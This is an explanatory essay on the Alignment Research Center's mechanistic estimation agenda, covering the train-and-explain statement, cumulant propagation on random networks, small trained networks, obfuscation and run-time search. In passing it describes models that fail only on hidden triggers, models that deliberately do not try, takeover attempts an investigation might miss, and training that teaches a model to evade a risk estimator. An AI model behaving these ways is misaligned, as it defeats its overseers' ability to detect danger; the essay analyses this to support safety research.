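The same trick works for any T. There are finitely many seeds, so E's code could contain an enormous table listing the best explanation for each. Looking up an entry takes little longer than reading the seed and writing out the explanation, and T must also read its seed and write out weights of similar length. If the MSP is true, each network has a good explanation to put in the table. Taken literally, the train-and-explain statement therefore follows from the MSP and gives no further guarantee that anyone can find an explanation.

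This is a flaw in the wording and seems easy to repair. One could limit E's code to a constant multiple of the length of T's code, or require a single program E to work for networks of every size. ARC clearly intends something like this, since it describes E as observing training and building the explanation gradually.

Even after the repair, E could depend on details of T, though this matters less the more training algorithms one explainer works for. Nearly all large networks are trained with variants of gradient descent, so one explainer for gradient descent would be almost as useful as a universal one. But T also includes the training data and the loss. If researchers had to design a new explainer for each new dataset, the scheme would be impractical even if each explainer ran fast.

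The formal statement treats two very different cases alike. The first is a small case that ARC is working on, a type of two-layer network. ARC wants an algorithm that reads the complete record of gradient descent and produces the explanation, whatever function the network was learning. The second is a hand-coded chess program, which Christiano discusses in the comments on *Returning to ARC*. People would have to write part of the explanation for that program themselves.

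### A network chosen by luck

Some training algorithms produce networks with surprising behaviour that no structure explains. The algorithm mentioned earlier does this by trying random networks until it finds a fluke. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple version with no context.

Suppose the weights are a 100-bit label, and the architecture scrambles the label together with a 20-bit input to give a 0 or a 1. If it scrambles them thoroughly enough, each label in effect gives an independent random function. T draws 2^20 labels at random, runs each label's function on all 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs, and keeps the label whose function has the highest average output.

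Each function's average is the result of about a million coin flips, so it is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of

0.5/√(2^20) ≈ 0.0005.

The highest of about a million such averages is typically about 0.5024, which is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Only a slightly larger share of 1s among its outputs distinguishes the function with that average from the others.

A mechanistic estimator without advice is not allowed to extrapolate, so it would run the function on some inputs and count each remaining input as one half. This always does better than sampling for an ordinary random function, but for the winner it misses the excess of 1s among the inputs it hasn't run.

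With little compute, this does no harm. Sampling with 10,000 runs has a typical error of 0.005, which is worse than the error from guessing 0.5. But with 350,000 runs, a third of the total, sampling's error falls to about 0.0008, while the estimator's error is still about 0.0016.

E has access to the selection process, so it can correct this just by reporting that θ was the highest of 2^20 random draws. G can then calculate, without running the function, that the average should be about 0.5024, with a typical error of 0.00012. Sampling would need about 17 million runs to match that accuracy, many more than the number of inputs.

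### Advice that the estimator cannot check

G has to accept E's report unchecked because it has no quick way to confirm it. The winner looks like any other random function, and G would have to run it on a large number of inputs to see that its average is too high. A complete record of the contest wouldn't help, since checking it would mean repeating T's runs, about a trillion of them.

ARC accepts this because it needs accuracy only on average over seeds. The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture must reject any string from an opponent trying to fool it, whereas G has to handle only the output of E, a program that the developer chose and ran.

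If G could use only advice that it can verify, it would need much more time. In the example, guessing 0.5 is as good as sampling with up to about 44,000 runs, and running every input takes about 24 times as many. An estimator allowed 24 times as long as sampling would therefore not need the report, because it could guess 0.5 at small budgets and run every input at larger ones.

The MSP's time limit allows a constant factor, which could be as large as 24. But the constant must not depend on how strongly T selects, and the factor G needs grows roughly in proportion to the bits of selection. T applied 20 bits, whereas an opponent who picked the worst of all 2^100 labels would apply 100, and G would then need about 130 times as long as sampling. In general, an opponent who can choose any weights applies |θ| bits of selection.

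Hence the extra factor of |θ| that ARC considers impractical: if advice had to be verifiable, G's time limit would become O(|θ| · Time(M_θ)/ε²).

The same issue arises in the MSP, where E has no training algorithm to observe. Eric Neyman, who also wrote ARC's post on the MSP, thinks the explanation may still be that θ gives a random function whose average happens to be far from one half. He argues that if an explanation may include the fact that a brute-force search chose the worst weights, it may equally include the fact that an all-knowing oracle did.

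### Explanation or history

It is debatable whether E's report explains anything. It describes how the function was chosen but not what the function does with its inputs. It also seems to break the rule from the 100-bit circuit, where the explanation described the structure and left the estimator to compute the 49%.

ARC acknowledges the tension and refines its position. An explanation should not assert randomness in θ that "happened by accident", but if a fact about the training process made the randomness unusual, the explanation should reflect that fact. The circuit's 49% was an accident, so the explanation should leave it out. The winner's average is high because T selected for it, so the explanation should reflect that selection.

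There is a case for counting such a report as an explanation. Suppose the weights now contain 1,024 labels, a 10-bit context picks one of them, and T has run a separate contest for each label. The single sentence "every label won a contest among 2^20 draws" describes how the functions arose, and G can deduce a good estimate from it in all 1,024 contexts without a list of the answers.

But accepting histories causes a problem when T is gradient descent. "Training selected these weights for low loss" is also a true report of selection, so an estimator could use it to predict low loss without any account of how the network achieves it. This would not help a developer find out whether the model behaves well only during tests.

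The context offers some protection, because this report gives the same prediction in every context. If average losses differ between contexts by a tenth as much as individual losses differ within one, the single prediction is as accurate as sampling only up to about 100 runs. To match sampling with more runs, G needs some information about how the network's behavior differs between contexts.

The ban on extrapolation also helps. In the contest, T ran the winner on every input, so its high average was measured over all of them. Gradient descent measures the loss only on training examples, and a mechanistic G may not assume that other inputs resemble these. However, the statement requires only G to be mechanistic. An E that sampled the network's behaviour and wrote its findings into π would not break the rules as written, though it would clearly go against their intent. Distinguishing a description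 of a network's structure from a record of its behaviour therefore still depends on ARC's informal sense of what an explanation is.

### What the explainer would cost

ARC calls a doubling of training compute "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe", but that figure assumes that E takes no longer than T. The formal statement is weaker, because Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)) allows any constant factor. An explainer ten times as slow as training would also satisfy it, and would bring the total to eleven times the compute of training alone. Running G takes additional compute. One estimate may take as long as sampling at the same tolerance, and the developer would need a new estimate at every step of training against the detector.

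## Results for random and partly trained networks

So far, ARC's estimators work best on untrained networks. ARC has an estimator that provably beats sampling on wide random networks, and a partial solution for networks with one trained layer. The largest fully trained network it believes it more or less understands has 32 weights.

The random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* are plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each of the L hidden layers multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n table of weights and applies an activation function such as ReLU to each result. One more table of weights produces the n outputs. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The estimator takes one network's weights and estimates the average of each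 output over all inputs. Averaging over networks as well would give zero by symmetry, but each individual network has its own averages.

### Cumulant propagation

The estimator describes each layer by its cumulants, statistics that generalise the mean and the variance. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X. The second-order cumulants are the variance κ(X, X) and the covariance κ(X, Y), which is the part of the average product that the means don't account for:

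E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips, coded as +1 and −1, and Z = XY. Each variable has mean 0, and any two are independent, so the covariances between them are 0. But XYZ always equals 1, so the third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is 1. If variables follow a joint bell curve, all their cumulants above the second order are zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve.

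Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries these statistics through the network without running it on any input. It starts with the inputs, which have variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants. At each layer, it does two things:

1. It passes the cumulants through the weights with an exact formula. Each new mean, for example, is a weighted sum of the old means.
2. It passes them through the activation function, which it approximates by the polynomial that fits best under a bell curve with the neuron's estimated mean and variance. It keeps only the cumulants up to some order K.

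It uses the means it computes for the outputs as its estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* classes this method as a deduction–projection estimator, which alternates between computing one step exactly and simplifying the result so that the description doesn't grow exponentially.

The first two layers show why a few cumulants can be enough. Each first-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of the inputs, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance of about 2. After ReLU, its average is about 0.56. A second-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of these outputs, so its mean is about 0.56 times the sum of its incoming weights, which the algorithm can compute directly. This weighted sum almost follows a bell curve, even though the individual ReLU outputs don't, because it has hundreds of nearly independent terms. Higher-order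 cumulants matter less as the network gets wider.

A naive version of the algorithm still fails because it cuts a series short in step 2. The series expresses the covariance of two neurons' outputs in powers of the covariance of their inputs. In a network 256 wide, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/16, so the discarded terms are tiny. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and the powers of 1 don't shrink. The algorithm therefore calculates cumulants more accurately when the same neuron appears in them more than once, and when K is odd it also tracks one extra sum of such cumulants. When the researchers removed both adjustments, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

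### What the theorems guarantee

With a fixed number of layers, one run of the network takes on the order of n² operations. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of about ε², so it takes time on the order of n²/ε².

Using cumulants up to order K, the algorithm achieves a squared error of order 1/n^K in time of order n^(K+1). Sampling would need n^K runs for the same accuracy, or n^(K+2) operations, which is n times as many. But if the target is slightly stricter than 1/n^K, the algorithm needs cumulants up to order K + 1, and its time also rises to n^(K+2). In the worst case, then, the algorithm takes about as long as sampling, so the paper's first theorem guarantees a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε².

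The second theorem improves this to n/ε². From the third order upwards, the table of highest-order cumulants has a regular structure, so the algorithm can store it in factorised form and save another factor of n. The improvement holds when ε² is at most of order 1/n². For n = 256, this means the error target must be at least as strict as the error sampling would reach with around 65,000 runs.

Both theorems assume polynomial activation functions, although the researchers believe they could extend the proofs to others such as ReLU. Both describe what happens as n grows while the number of layers stays fixed, and ε may not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. They don't guarantee an advantage at any particular width.

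Random networks need no explanation because no process has built structure into their weights. ARC fits them into the matching sampling principle (MSP) by treating all the weights as context and leaving θ empty, so there is nothing to explain. The estimator can treat different neurons as nearly independent because they are nearly independent for almost all random weights. But the theorems bound only the average squared error over random networks, which allows large errors on a few of them. Training selects particular weights, and under the transfer bound this selection could make the average error vastly larger, so the theorems give no useful guarantee for a trained network.

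### Measurements on random networks

ARC tested the algorithms on ReLU networks 4 to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, it ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With width 256 and four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the operations. For large widths n, the error fell in proportion to 1/n^K, as predicted. Two other activation functions gave similar results. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about ten.

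These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Measured by running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, which Hilton attributes to the lack of any serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

The advantage is larger for rare events. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with 5,695 sampling runs, which take a similar number of operations. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, around 1 in 570,000. It beat all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

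This is more than the MSP requires for events this rare. But the events in this experiment lie in the tail of a nearly bell-shaped distribution whose width the algorithm has already estimated. If a trained model fails only in response to a particular trigger, its failures need not be extreme values of anything the algorithm tracks, and estimating their frequency would require knowing about the trigger.

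The researchers also used the estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower an estimated loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees cover only random networks and a network soon stops being random as it trains. The small widths may also have reduced efficiency, since the method relies on wide layers.

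### Deep and recurrent networks

Depth is the main weakness of cumulant propagation, because each layer's errors feed into the next. At width 256, the best versions outperform sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they begin to do worse than sampling once K reaches 4. The researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. If so, deeper networks also have to be wider for the method to work.

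In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, offered prizes for better estimators of random ReLU networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. In a warm-up round on networks with eight hidden layers, the best entries appear to have combined ARC's third-order algorithm with learned networks that took its estimates as input. Phase 1 used deeper networks, with 32 layers of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

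The conjectured formula makes this unsurprising. If we ignore the constant, third-order cumulants give a relative squared error of (32/256)³, or 1/512. The contest's budget allowed about 65,000 runs of the network, which reduces sampling's error to about 1/65,000. Phase 2, which closed in October 2026, used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep and allowed about as many runs. The formula then gives an error of (16/1,024)³, or about 1/262,000, so cumulant methods should be more competitive. AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower for this reason, but expected depth to remain a challenge.

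The MSP is supposed to hold for every architecture, so deep random networks are a gap in the evidence for it. The Phase 1 results are only mild evidence against it, because a few weeks of competition could have missed a better mechanistic method.

Random recurrent networks are another open case, which ARC expects to be much harder. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so its activations already depend on the weights that will act on them next, whereas each layer of a random MLP has new weights that are independent of everything before them. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, and ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in them than in random MLPs. It thinks an estimator for these networks might be major progress towards the full MSP.

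### Training as the inductive step

In Hilton's comparison with a proof by induction, random networks are the base case because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates an explanation after each gradient step so that it fits the new network. If this update took about as long as the gradient step, the explaining algorithm E in the train-and-explain statement could repeat it throughout training.

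Hilton thinks an explanation becomes necessary because training can make specific high-order cumulants much more important than they are in a random network. The estimator can't track all of them, since a layer of 256 neurons has more than 180 million fourth-order cumulants and the number grows rapidly with the order. He suspects that the explanation could indicate which ones to track, and that small updates would keep the explanation current as the network changes.

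The analogy with proof by induction is imperfect because an approximate explanation can get slightly worse at each step, whereas a proof loses nothing. If each gradient step increased the error by 0.01%, 100,000 steps would multiply it by about 22,000. The inductive step would therefore have to correct earlier errors, or at least stop them from growing.

The base case may also be too narrow. Under one proposal described earlier, the explanation is a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. The estimator would then have to work for draws from that distribution, which ARC has found difficult even in a much simpler problem.

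In that problem, the estimator is given k random vectors and must estimate how often a random direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with all of them. Each vector defines a half-space, so the answer is the size of the region where the half-spaces overlap. It is also the probability that a one-layer random ReLU network outputs only zeros. ARC's solution adds one half-space at a time and approximates the result by a low-degree polynomial after each step. Related methods work for the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s, a quantity similar to the determinant, and for the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula.

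The half-space method assumes that the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. ARC believes it can also handle vectors that favour one direction in a simple way, though some details remain. In November 2025 it had no general solution for vectors drawn from an arbitrary bell curve, even if the estimator is given the exact curve. The problem was also open for learned half-spaces, where training chooses the vectors to minimise some loss. ARC did not know whether the estimator would need an explanation in that case, or whether the problem was simple enough to solve without one.

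### A network with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output. The first-layer weights stay random. Gradient descent trains only the second-layer weights v, to make the output match some target function. Before the final activation function, the network computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … ,

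with one term for each hidden neuron, where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i and σ is the activation function. To estimate the average output, the estimator needs to know how f varies over random inputs.

Cumulant propagation can fail at this even though it describes each hidden neuron well. For example, the variance of f is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of hidden neurons, each multiplied by the two neurons' weights in v. Each covariance is a series in powers of the small number c described above, and the algorithm might drop the terms from c⁶ onward. For random v this is harmless, because the dropped terms are tiny and mostly cancel. But a million hidden neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so tiny terms can have a large sum. If the layer is wide enough compared with the input, training can produce a v for which the lower powers cancel and the c⁶ terms all add up. Most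 of the variance of f is then in the dropped terms.

ARC instead describes f directly as a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor, a table with d dimensions and n₀^d entries. With ten inputs, the tensor of degree 1 has ten entries, while the tensor of degree 4 has 10,000. These tensors are the explanation, and ARC calculates that all the necessary ones fit within the MSP's length limit if the number of neurons in the hidden layer exceeds the number of runs that sampling would use.

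This solution doesn't quite fit ARC's statement of the problem, which treats the first-layer weights as context. Under the MSP, an explanation may not depend on the context, but the tensors depend on those weights. Counting the first layer as part of θ fixes this. It also makes more sense for training, because gradient descent fits v to one particular first layer.

ARC believes that E could learn the tensors in parallel with gradient descent, and a rough calculation supports this. When gradient descent trains on an example x, it changes each vᵢ in proportion to the error and to neuron i's output on x. The change in f at any other input x′ is therefore proportional to the sum of σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′) over all the hidden neurons. In a very wide layer, this sum is close to its average over random weights, which depends only on x and x′. So E can update the tensors from the training example and the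 error, without going through the neurons one by one. The update takes roughly one operation per tensor entry, so if the tensors have no more than about n₁ entries in total, it takes less work than the gradient step, which uses all n₀ × n₁ first-layer weights. The approximation would still have to stay accurate throughout training.

The part still unsolved in November 2025 was computing the answer from the tensors. The variance of f follows easily from the squares of the tensor entries. The third cumulant requires combining tensors three at a time, matching up their dimensions in every possible way, and higher cumulants involve more tensors and many more ways to match them. The complete sum is infinite. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For a layer that is only large, ARC was looking for ways to combine the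 tensors faster and to recognise early which combinations are too small to matter.

A full solution would still cover only a mild form of training. The first layer never changes, so the network can only recombine the random features it started with. ARC lists training both layers, adding more layers and using a narrower hidden layer as further steps.

### Fully trained networks with up to 432 weights

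The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents fully trained recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights. The researchers have worked most on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. They want to deduce each network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as they could measure it by sampling.

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
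|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one. The 10-weight network computes a score for each position, and the difference between the scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and constant within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In four wedges, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger proves that the network answers correctly. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, and there a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only in a sliver next to that line, and the sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000. This estimate is close to the measured error rate, and sampling would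 need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC also applied surprise accounting to this explanation. The checks on the weights contribute 14 bits, the comparisons in the four wedges contribute 4 bits, and the near-equality in the other two contributes about 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly the amount of selection that training applied, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

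The same method becomes impractical for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-weight network, the researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. For the 432-weight network, they looked for recognisable parts instead, and found five neurons that track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. They extended this idea to build a network by hand. It reaches 99% accuracy, higher than the trained network, but has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections that don't correspond to anything in the hand-built version. The researchers also couldn't account for the errors in their approximations, so their understanding did not yield a good estimate of the accuracy.

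Training may not be the only obstacle, because these networks are recurrent and only 16 neurons wide, and ARC can't yet handle random networks that are recurrent or narrow either. The two successes are evidence that good explanations of small trained networks exist, but little evidence about how hard they are to find. People worked out the explanations by studying the finished weights, without an algorithm that followed training.

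A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-weight network exactly from its weights. The code is private, and the reported result matches a sampled accuracy to all six decimal places. Two independent calculations would be unlikely to agree so closely unless the sample contained more than 100 billion inputs. The method seems more likely to classify the errors within the sample than to predict how many there will be.

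Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. This shift suggests that researchers can't do so for large networks with current methods, but it doesn't suggest that it is impossible. It is weaker evidence about ARC's approach, because those teams wanted explanations that people could understand, which ARC doesn't require.

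## Structure hidden in the weights or produced at run time

Researchers explained the smallest AlgZoo networks from their finished weights. Cryptography gives a strong reason to think this approach can't always work, even when researchers completely understand a network's task and data. Some networks also search, learn or run programs during use, so part of their structure forms only after training.

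### Obfuscated weights

An obfuscator is an algorithm that rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing but is hard to understand. Ideally, the rewritten program would reveal nothing beyond what anyone could learn by running it. In 2001, cryptographers proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and they proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Under iO, if two programs of the same size compute the same function and both are obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell which obfuscated version came from which program.

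This is more useful than it sounds. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) gives the example of a banking program that contains a password. If another program of the same size does the same job without revealing the password, the obfuscated version of the first must hide it too. Otherwise, someone could tell the two obfuscated versions apart by looking for the password. The same reasoning leads to what cryptographers call best-possible obfuscation. According to *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026), a program obfuscated this way reveals no more than any equivalent program does.

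Now suppose someone obfuscates the network from the earlier example, which fails only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions all hold. If finding those conditions is infeasible in even one other program of the same size that computes the same function, then no efficient explainer can find them in the obfuscated network.

Obfuscation can also spoil mechanistic estimates of common events. If a network outputs 1 on 90% of inputs for a reason that obfuscation conceals, sampling estimates that rate just as accurately as before, but a mechanistic estimator could do far worse because it is not allowed to extrapolate from samples.

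The explanation still exists, but obfuscation prevents recovering it from the finished weights. The plain network provides most of the explanation and is normally shorter than the obfuscated one. If the explanation also included the obfuscator's random choices, a verifier could check that the two networks match by obfuscating the plain network again with the same choices and comparing the result with the weights.

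Researchers broke many early candidates for iO. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* how to build it from four well-studied assumptions, one of which a large quantum computer could break. Lattice-based candidates might resist quantum computers, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that all of them rely on non-standard assumptions, many of which have already failed.

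Obfuscating a language model this way is not yet practical. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography’s Ultimate Challenge* reports Buterin's estimate that current schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, even at modest levels of security. For now, iO matters because it limits what researchers can promise. If it is possible, no efficient method can recover the structure of every network from its finished weights.

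### Watching the structure enter

Michael Winer of ARC accepts that analysing obfuscated weights would be hopeless in the worst case. He describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as hiding everything except a program's input-output behaviour. That description fits a stronger kind of obfuscation, which is impossible in general, but iO is enough for his argument. He replied in 2026 that the explainer should watch the training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

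Winer hopes that whenever the model learns a fact, the explanation will come to include it too. His examples of such facts are that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and that certain Go positions call for certain moves. If a model had a harmful plan that relied on a fact unknown to humans, the estimator would also contain that fact, and its estimate of the risk would reflect the plan. Winer grants that this loosely amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest.

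How much it helps to watch the training depends on where the hidden structure came from. Suppose the training algorithm T uses its seed to generate a program, obfuscates the program and stores the result in the weights. The explaining algorithm E has the same seed, so it can generate the same program and write it down in plain form. This takes no longer than running T, because E can skip the obfuscation. Encrypting T's intermediate steps would not hide the program either. Fully homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but if T took the key from its seed, E has the key too. The estimator G receives the plain program, so it can do at least as well as if the program had never been obfuscated.

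Suppose instead that somebody wrote and obfuscated the program beforehand, and that T's code contains only the obfuscated version, which T copies into the weights. E can then follow every step of T without encountering the plain program. A suitable E still exists, with the plain program written into its code, and it satisfies the train-and-explain statement because E may depend on T. Limiting the length of E's code to a constant multiple of T's, as suggested earlier, would not exclude this E, since the plain program is shorter than the obfuscated one. But the statement provides no way to find this E. If the obfuscation is secure and hides the relevant structure, no efficient method could recover that structure from T's code.

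An explainer that had also watched the original programmer at work would not have this problem. So Winer's reply holds only if the explainer sees the whole process that put structure into the network, which may start long before the training run.

This problem can arise even if nobody tries to hide anything. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts from weights that already contain most of the model's structure, perhaps with no record of how they were produced. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025 and became a critic of its agenda, raised the case of a company that only continues training an old base model. He thought ARC's position was that this could make its plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

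If the company had kept the original code, data and seed, E could repeat the original training and record it this time. But if fine-tuning took 1% as much computation as the original training, E would need about a hundred times as long as T. The missing record would then make the explanation much slower to produce, but without the code, data and seed, the developer might have no way to recover the record.

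### Whether gradient descent would hide structure

So far, T has been an arbitrary algorithm designed to obfuscate programs. This leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent could produce similarly hidden structure.

With the right starting network, gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, then some network of polynomial size can learn it almost as accurately when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time. They construct the starting weights so that each update carries out part of the other algorithm, with some of the weights serving as its memory. These starting weights don't depend on which function from the class the network has to learn. Each example comes with random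 bits, in case the imitated algorithm needs them.

Gradient descent could therefore imitate an algorithm that writes an obfuscated program into its memory. Whether E could explain the result would again depend on the source of the secret. If the algorithm made the program from the random bits that came with the examples, E would have those bits too. If the starting weights already contained the program in obfuscated form, E would have only the obfuscated version.

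However, this universality is fragile. Abbe and Sandon also show that it disappears when each update averages over many examples and a little noise is added to the weights. For a network of polynomial size, they prove that

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

Here m is the number of examples per update, σ is the size of the noise, and J is the total size of the updates the network would make if the labels were random. CP, the cross-predictability, is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class. For parities of randomly chosen subsets of n bits, CP is 2^(−n), because two different parities are uncorrelated. When m is very large, the bound is then close to 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

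This is because a single example contains exact information, which averaging blurs. If each update averages over all possible inputs, then for large enough n the network fails to learn random parities, even with up to 2^(n/10) steps and exponentially small noise. For 1,000-bit inputs, that would be about 10^30 steps. The bound is much weaker for batches of ordinary size. Even with a trillion examples per update, the last factor is about 0.001, and J/σ can easily exceed 1,000.

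The starting weights matter more for ordinary training. A reviewer of the conference version, *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), pointed out that the constructed network is so complex that the result may not apply to networks people use. A follow-up, *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), stresses that, under mild cryptographic assumptions, no particular network can learn everything that is efficiently learnable. It suggests that even mild restrictions on the starting weights might severely limit what gradient descent can learn, and cites work showing that merely requiring the network's initial output to be close to zero can make a significant difference.

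Abbe and Sandon conjecture, roughly, that if a target function is almost uncorrelated with the outputs of randomly initialized networks, training such a network to learn it will fail, with or without noise. If so, ordinary training needs some initial correlation. Cryptographic secrets usually don't provide any, because a partly correct key is typically no more useful than a wrong one.

Obfuscation also has no obvious benefit for a network in training, since the obfuscated version of a program has the same loss as the plain one and needs more weights. At least some of the structure in ordinary networks is visible. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes large models as starting out unorganised and gradually acquiring structure, and lists several cases in which researchers have found the parts of a network that perform a specific task. These cases are weak evidence about the rest of the structure,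 since researchers can report only what they find. ARC's 432-weight network also shows that a network can be hard to explain even when it involves no cryptography.

Ordinary training from random weights therefore seems unlikely to produce anything like iO. The worry is greater if developers follow ARC's plan and train a model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Changes that make the estimator miss a danger would then lower the loss, just as changes that remove the danger would. Training would only need to find something that this particular estimator fails to detect, not perfect obfuscation. E would still have access to every update, but it would have to be good enough to identify what the update was doing.

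### Search and learning at run time

A complete record of training doesn't contain structure that appears later. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, one reader gives the example of KataGo, a program that plays Go at a strongly superhuman level. Its neural network is fairly small because the program combines it with a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. An explanation made during training could cover the network and the search procedure, but it becomes clear only during the search which continuations matter in a given position. Similarly, a language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, or write a program and run it.

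In the train-and-explain statement, the explanation cannot depend on the context c, so it gives G no specific advice about structure that the network creates in response to c. G does get more time when the network searches, because its time limit is proportional to the network's running time. If the network evaluates a million plans before it answers, G can do a comparable amount of work. Run-time search therefore doesn't refute the matching sampling principle (MSP), but it extends Christiano's second bet, because explaining what a search finds must not be much harder than the search itself, even when the search happens after training.

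G also has to estimate an average over many inputs, and each input may lead to a different search. Analysing every search separately would be too slow, so the explanation would have to describe how such searches usually turn out, and G would have to detect when a particular context makes them turn out differently.

Christiano's comments on *Returning to ARC* illustrate this with a hypothetical chess network that doesn't play to win in certain games. The estimator should give a lower chance of winning in those games, because the explanation has to capture how trying makes a win more likely, but it would never output a statement that the network isn't trying. Likewise, if developers ask for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. Christiano notes an exception for a takeover that even the investigation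 would miss.

These expectations are most plausible when the mechanism responsible for the difference is already in the weights, such as a learned rule for when to play badly. They are harder to justify for a plan that a model produces at run time from documents in its input. The weights contain the ability to plan, but G would have to compute the resulting plan itself.

Another reader asked whether ARC's approach would work for AI systems whose weights keep changing after release, and Christiano did not reply. One could treat the changes as further training and keep the explanation current by running E alongside them, but estimates made before release would then describe an outdated network. To predict how the system will change, G would have to treat the later learning as part of the network's run-time behaviour, without an explanation of what the network will learn.

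### Random programs as a test

ARC describes a version of the MSP without training. The context c is a random program for a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. It runs on a random input x for at most a million steps. There are no weights to explain and no advice, so an estimator has to find everything by itself. If this version of the MSP holds, a single mechanistic estimator G can still match the accuracy of sampling, on average over random programs, in time O(1/ε²), since a million steps counts as a constant.

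Most random programs do nothing interesting, so a crude estimate followed by some test runs should be enough for them. But a few have interesting structure by chance. As ε shrinks, G has to converge to the right answer for those as well, although it may take longer. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold" and thinks G would probably have to search for structure systematically. It might have to detect, for example, that a program ignores most of its input, repeats the same few steps, or contains a calculation that always succeeds for some mathematical reason.

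A rough calculation suggests this isn't hopeless. Suppose all programs that start with a certain 20-bit string share some structure that makes the crude estimate wrong. About one random program in a million (2^20) starts with this string, so an error on these programs adds only about a millionth of its size to the average error. G can ignore them until its budget reaches roughly a million runs. By then, it has enough time to try every 20-bit explanation, if testing one takes about as long as running the program.

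G could keep up in this way if structure that takes k bits of luck to produce always had an explanation of about k bits that took little computation to test. A short program whose behaviour had only a very long explanation would be a problem, unless G could find the explanation while running the program, as running the Game of Life reveals gliders.

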